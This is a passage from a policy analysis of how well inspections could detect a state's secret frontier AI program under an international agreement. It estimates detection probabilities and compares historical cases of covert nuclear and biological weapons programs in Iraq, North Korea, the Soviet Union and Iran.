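A monopoly does little to help find hidden sites. With or without one, a large undeclared data center is a violation if members have promised to declare them all, and searchers need the same satellites, chip records and informants to find it. A monopoly might make a large secret team of frontier researchers slightly easier to find, because a country with no frontier laboratories of its own has fewer places where such a team could work without attracting questions.

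A much stricter monopoly would help more. If members gave up all their large data centers and received AI services from the project, inspectors could treat any big collection of chips outside the project as suspicious without knowing what it was computing. But members would depend on the project for a vital part of their economies, and a state that feared losing access would have a stronger motive to build a secret program as insurance. Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim therefore holds for the depth of inspections at declared sites, but much less for the search that a covert program is most likely to face.

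### What detection probability is realistic?

A detection probability means little without a time period. The critic gives a figure of over 70 percent but no period, while Plan A considers a period of ten years. The table shows what such estimates imply for shorter periods if a program is equally likely to be found at any time.

| Chance of discovery within ten years | Within two years | Within nine months |
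|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 90% | 37% | 16% |
| 99% | 60% | 29% |

A program that will almost certainly be found eventually may therefore have a good chance of succeeding first. The chances of detection in the table are probably too low for the early months, when the state is moving chips, building the site and recruiting staff. They may be too high for a state that did all this before the agreement began.

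The ranges below are rough judgments based on the evidence in this section. They assume that the partners make a serious effort and that the cheating state is competent.

| Program | Plausible chance of detection | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training at a declared site, with today's methods | 20–60% in a year | Weak |
| The same, with tested monitoring equipment installed | 80–95% in a year | Moderate, but most of the equipment doesn't exist yet |
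| Hidden, 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 50–85% in two years | Weak |
| Hidden, 500,000 H100-equivalents | 25–65% in two years | Weak |
| Hidden, 500,000 H100-equivalents | 70–95% in ten years | Moderate, since Plan A's authors and their critic roughly agree |
| Hidden, under 100,000 H100-equivalents | 5–35% in two years | Very weak |

The member in the running example complies if the chance of being caught is at least 50 percent. The evidence supports a chance that high fairly well for a program that needs ten years. For a program of 500,000 H100-equivalents that needs only two years, 50 percent is well within the plausible range, so a government could reasonably conclude from the same evidence either that it would be caught or that it would escape. Members with unusually good security services should expect their chance of being caught to be near the bottom of each range.

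Trials could narrow these ranges before anyone signs an agreement. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for red-teaming, in which experts try to defeat a proposed system. Most such plans so far concern monitoring declared data centers. A government could also test the search for hidden ones by setting up a cluster of known size on its own territory, telling an ally only that it exists, and timing how long the ally takes to find it.

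## What do secret nuclear and biological programs show?

Nobody has yet caught a state running a secret frontier AI program, so the closest evidence comes from secret nuclear and biological weapons programs. Several governments worked on these weapons after promising not to, and defectors, inspectors and archives have since revealed much about how they did it. In 1946, American officials also designed a shared project for atomic energy, much like a shared AI project. The plan was never carried out, but its designers thought hard about how a member might cheat.

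### An international monopoly on the atom

In January 1946, the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. They first tried to devise an inspection system but gave up. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not protect states that obeyed a ban on atomic weapons from states that broke it.

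Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve much of the same work, so inspectors would have to judge what a state intended. They would need about 300 people to guard against diversion at a single enrichment plant, which concentrates the kind of uranium that can explode. Able scientists wouldn't want to spend their careers checking other people's meters, and an inspection agency that did no research would fall behind those it was watching. The consultants also saw that suspicion reinforces itself, because a state that distrusts its neighbors has a strong reason to start its own secret program.

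The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, enrichment plants and large reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could keep activities that the consultants considered safe, such as running small research reactors and power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have treated to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that denaturing isn't technically possible.

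Under this plan, any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its intended use. Barnard and colleagues thought it far easier to discover an operation that shouldn't exist than to show that someone is misusing a lawful one. Emery-Xu and colleagues claim the same advantage for an International Monopoly on AI. Barnard and colleagues also expected the Authority's geologists and engineers to learn, through their ordinary work, much of what an inspector needs to know. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, they could take their evidence to an international court and ask for access.

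The argument depended on uranium being indispensable for a bomb. The consultants wrote that the problem would be vastly harder if a state could get atomic energy from clay or iron. AI chips are a reasonable counterpart to uranium, since only a few factories make them. But an international body could have taken control of all uranium in 1946 without disrupting much, because it had few commercial uses, whereas ordinary businesses now need AI chips by the million.

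A country could also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants thought an international guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries. A state that seized those on its soil would then face rivals with similar ones on theirs. Plan A also relies on the location of facilities, but it puts data centers where a rival can destroy them. Under the 1946 plan, a seizure would merely start an arms race between roughly equal rivals. That would deter the member in the running example only if it valued such a race at less than the 30 it gets by complying.

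American officials roughly estimated both leakage and the response window. Acheson's committee judged that the facts the United States would have to reveal during negotiations might save a well-equipped country as much as a year out of five. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan, said in his speech that a state that seized a plant would need 12 months to build a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

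### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946, with his own changes. He added automatic punishment for violations, which went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He also insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator, because a bomb could be used before a debate ended.

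Several Americans thought he was arguing over the wrong issue. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by declaring war, and a veto couldn't stop them. Deterrence would therefore depend on whether governments were willing to fight, which no voting rule could settle. Iklé later raised the same problem about penalties in general.

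Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote amounted to a defeat because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history.

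Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for several separate reasons, any of which might have been enough. The order of the steps favored the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. Monitoring thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would also have exposed secrets the Soviets considered vital, the same trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

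Stalin had also ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In inspection-game terms, both states preferred staying out to joining and complying, so better inspections could not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence analysts even though they knew it wanted one.

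### Iraq: inspectors in the wrong buildings

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising to forgo nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check its nuclear material. It had research reactors from the Soviet Union and France, and the physicist who apparently ran its secret program had trained in Britain.

In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. The next year, Iraqi scientists began secret work on enrichment. Historians still argue about what the attack changed. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Davis and Kay, who both inspected Iraq after the Gulf War, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraqi officials told them much the same, but they consider Iraq's intentions before the attack unknown.

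Much of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. Under the rules of the time, they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Thorne (1992) writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the areas they saw covered little more than a quarter of the site. The agency could have demanded a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so, and there is no record of any government asking for one in Iraq.

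Iraq's main method used huge magnets to separate the two kinds of uranium. The United States had used it during the Second World War and then abandoned it, so experts considered it obsolete and didn't expect anyone to try it again. The consultants of 1946 had warned that an inspector can't look intelligently for a factory whose principle is unknown. Experts overlooked Iraq's method even though its principle was in the open literature.

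Iraq rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because it thought that buying the equipment would attract attention. The risk of detection therefore influenced Iraq's choice of method but did not stop the program.

By 1991, Iraq's nuclear program had about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and had cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, 8 of a planned 70 separators were running. The finished plant could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough for a bomb. The IAEA, however, later found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material, and judged that the country still faced significant hurdles in building a device (Acronym Institute, *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council*).

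The war exposed Iraq's program. An American plane, diverted from another mission, hit a building at Tarmiya whose purpose the Americans had misunderstood. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people rushing to remove equipment. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In May 1991, the first team found wrecked buildings and an electricity supply far too large for their stated use. During its visit, a man defected and said he had worked as an engineer on a huge magnetic enrichment project.

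In June, inspectors arrived without warning at a military camp. Guards kept them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors chased the trucks and photographed the equipment, and Iraqi security men fired at the pursuing inspectors. Iraq declared its enrichment programs on July 7, about nine years after the work began.

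After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began preparing a faster route to a single bomb, using enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel. The war interrupted the work, and Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995. Inspectors came twice a year, so they might well have discovered the missing fuel too late. The IAEA's timeliness goals address this danger.

Inspectors had dismantled Iraq's program by 1998. They could do so because Iraq had lost a war that it had started for reasons unrelated to the program. Nobody knows what other governments would have done if they had found the magnets in 1988.

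Iraq was later the subject of a false alarm, which suggests that a state that has cheated once may find it almost impossible to prove that it has stopped. By late January 2003, the IAEA had made 139 inspections at 106 Iraqi sites. It had visited eight places that other governments suspected and found no sign of nuclear work at any of them. The United States led an invasion in March, partly because it believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. American investigators afterward found no such effort.

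### Searching for what states don't declare

*Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) attributes the failure to detect Iraq's nuclear program for a decade to loopholes in the safeguards of the 1980s. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how governments responded by greatly strengthening the system. In 1992, the IAEA's board reaffirmed the right to special inspections. The agency, which had avoided working with intelligence services, began to accept their tips. In 1997, the board approved the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state may add to its existing safeguards.

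A state with a protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, related research, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already at a nuclear site and ask to see another building there. They can also wipe surfaces to collect uranium particles, which may reveal enrichment years after it happened. These measures are meant to check that a declaration is complete as well as correct.

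About 140 states now have a protocol in force. One early result came from South Korea. In 2004, a few months after its protocol took effect, the country reported that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier.

Baker finds no known major failure of IAEA safeguards in states with an Additional Protocol, whereas the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because there have been few known attempts to cheat under the stronger rules. A state that plans to cheat can also refuse to sign. North Korea never had a protocol, and Iran has applied one only for limited periods.

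A shared AI project could copy the broader declarations by asking members to report large purchases of electrical transformers and cooling equipment as well as chips. Swabs would not work, because a training run, unlike enrichment, leaves no traces that a laboratory can identify once its owners have removed the machines.

### North Korea: a penalty that released the cheat

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first let inspectors examine its nuclear material in 1992. The inspectors' measurements didn't match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. After a crisis in which it threatened to leave the treaty, North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States in October 1994.

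North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium reactors at Yongbyon and the plant there for extracting plutonium from used fuel. It also promised to take steps to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment. In return, it would receive 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze. The deal postponed the full inspections needed to establish North Korea's past nuclear activities until the reactor project was well advanced.

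North Korea obtained centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American intelligence agencies noticed suspicious purchases and concluded in 2002 that North Korea was building an enrichment plant. The work had probably been under way for four to six years by then, though its start date is uncertain.

People still disagree about how far the program had advanced. American diplomats said that North Korean officials admitted to the program at a meeting in October 2002, but North Korea denied this. In 2007, American officials said they had only moderate confidence that North Korea was still working toward a production-scale plant. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

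The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted its reactor. It also extracted enough plutonium for several bombs from about 8,000 used fuel rods that inspectors had been watching. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

The Americans had a fair reason to stop rewarding a state that was cheating. But the enrichment plant was probably years from producing a bomb's worth of uranium, while the fuel rods could yield plutonium within months. By ending the deal, the Americans lost the plutonium freeze, which was the restraint that mattered most at the time. Suspending some of the benefits while keeping the freeze might have worked better, although North Korea might have refused. Expelling a member from a shared AI project would also risk losing the restraints that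 member still observed.

North Korea also had little left to lose. The reactors were years behind schedule, and builders had poured the first foundation concrete only in August 2002. The centrifuge purchases don't show whether North Korea wanted a hedge against a deal it expected to fail or had never meant to comply.

### The Soviet Union: a treaty without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty created no inspectorate. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Moscow benefited mainly from the restraint of others, and the United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969.

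The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its program. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organization founded in the early 1970s. By most estimates, tens of thousands of people worked on the program. Its scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons plant, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Nobody could investigate freely, so foreign scientists disagreed about the cause for more than a decade, and even a fatal leak was not enough to prove a violation.

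Clearer evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. That was 17 years after the treaty opened for signature. The Soviet military already had biological weapons by then, so the evidence came too late for a response to matter. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had continued despite the treaty.

The consequences were mild. The United States and Britain raised the matter privately, partly because they didn't want to damage their relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on mutual visits, but these stopped within a few years, and foreign inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories.

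The Soviet Union had no share to forfeit and little punishment to fear, so being caught would have left it hardly worse off than complying. This means R is close to C and the deterrence threshold is close to 1, so even good inspections might not have deterred it. Inspections could still have provided reassurance. Former Soviet scientists have said they believed that the Americans were secretly continuing their own program. It is unclear how much this belief influenced Soviet leaders, but the treaty gave them no way to check it.

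### Iran: a shareholder that received nothing

In 1975, the shah's government in Iran acquired an indirect 10 percent stake in a shared enrichment project, Eurodif. The French-led company built a plant in southern France to supply several European countries. Iran lent about $1 billion toward the plant and expected a tenth of the output. Shareholders had a claim to enriched uranium but were not taught how to make it.

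After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers abandoned most of the shah's nuclear plans and stopped paying. When they later asked for the uranium, France refused to deliver it. The two governments quarreled over the loan until they settled in 1991. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that they can't rely on foreign suppliers, although Iran was the first to back out of the deal.

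Iran was also a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. Iran later told the agency that it had begun centrifuge work in 1985. In 1987 it bought drawings and parts from the Khan network. The quarrel with France was unresolved at the time, but Iran was also at war with Iraq, which gave it a more urgent reason to want a bomb. We can't tell from the dates which mattered more. Iran has always denied seeking nuclear weapons, but the IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a weapon before the end of 2003.

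In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The source of its information is disputed, and American officials said they already knew about the site. Satellite photos published in December showed two suspect sites, but the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) explained that only inspectors on the ground could establish what they were for. Inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and later found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges. By then, about 17 years had passed since the work began.

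Iran may not have broken its safeguards agreement by building Natanz without declaring it. Under the rules Iran then followed, a state did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and the main plant was still under construction. But Iran had clearly broken the agreement in other ways, by importing uranium and testing centrifuges with it without telling the IAEA.

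The discovery came early enough for a response. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons program and was very unlikely to have enough uranium for a bomb even by late 2009, according to an estimate published by the Acronym Institute. But the response didn't stop enrichment. Iran declared the plant and kept expanding it through years of negotiations and sanctions. At the end of August 2007, the IAEA was still sending Iran written questions about its centrifuge program, according to a report on the Acronym Institute site. In 2009, American, British and French leaders revealed another undeclared plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025.

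Iran's stake in Eurodif taught it little about enrichment, and France could withhold the enriched uranium. In theory, both features made the stake useful for deterring cheating, but a member whose partners can withhold its supply also has a reason to want its own. If the member in the running example expected to receive nothing from its 30 percent share, whether or not it complied, the partners would need a 69 percent chance of detection to deter it, instead of 50 percent.

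### Comparing the four programs

The last row of the table gives the term in the inspection game that each case illustrates best.

| | Iraq | North Korea | Soviet Union | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | No nuclear weapons | Freeze plutonium work, no enrichment | No biological weapons | No nuclear weapons |
| What it received | Research reactors, training | Fuel oil, unfinished reactors | Other states' restraint | Some nuclear aid, no uranium from Eurodif |
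| What inspectors could see | Declared material | The frozen plutonium site | Nothing | Declared material |
| Who or what exposed it | War, a defector, then inspectors | American intelligence | A defector | An opposition group, then inspectors |
| Delay | 9 years | 4–6 years | 17 years | 17 years |
| What followed | Forced dismantling | End of the freeze, a bomb by 2006 | Private protests, partial visits | Sanctions, open enrichment |
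| Best illustrates | Detection probability (p) | Caught payoff (R) | Penalty (P) | Share (s) |

Routine inspections did not expose any of these programs. Inspectors were much more effective once someone had told them where to look, as in Iraq after the defection and in Iran after the announcement about Natanz. Inspectors for a shared AI project would probably also rely on tips to find hidden data centers, because they would spend most of their time at declared ones.

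### Why the cases don't give a detection rate

All four programs came to light, and at least the Iraqi and Iranian ones were found before the state had a weapon. But the table can include only programs that somebody found. Eight known programs would mean a detection rate of 80 percent if there had been ten in all, or 20 percent if there had been forty, and historians would have the same eight to study either way.

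Governments that considered cheating and decided against it are missing too. They may have left a few papers in an archive, but there is no program to find. Better inspections could therefore lead to fewer discoveries, because fewer states would try to cheat.

The states that do cheat also tend to be the ones that expect to escape detection. In the earlier example, inspections deterred every careless state but not the careful ones, whose programs inspectors would find only 27 percent of the time. Even a complete record of secret programs would then show a detection rate of 27 percent. Someone reading it might wrongly conclude that the inspections were nearly useless, because the record would leave out the states they deterred.

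The discovery delays, which average about 12 years, have similar problems. If a program were equally likely to be found at any time, that average would imply a 15 percent chance of discovery within two years and a 6 percent chance within nine months. These figures would be lower if they included programs that are still hidden, and higher if they included programs that intelligence agencies noticed early and stopped quietly. Better inspections than these states faced would also raise them. Late discovery was also less harmful because nuclear work was slow. Iraq still had no bomb after nine years, whereas a secret AI program might need only a year or two to succeed.

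The cases also provide a little more evidence about how well people keep secrets. If Iraq's program employed an average of 3,500 scientists, half its final number, for nine years, they worked 31,500 person-years before a defector gave inspectors a clear account of it. At that rate, a secret shared by 500 people would have about a 1 percent chance of leaking within nine months, compared with 4 percent under the most pessimistic assumption in the earlier calculation.

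Iraq was a police state at war for most of those years, and people in a more open country would probably talk sooner. Also, a program that leaked in its first year would probably never have grown large enough to become a famous case. Still, Iraq and the Soviet Union both hid programs with thousands of staff for years, so partners can't assume they would soon find out about a large secret program.
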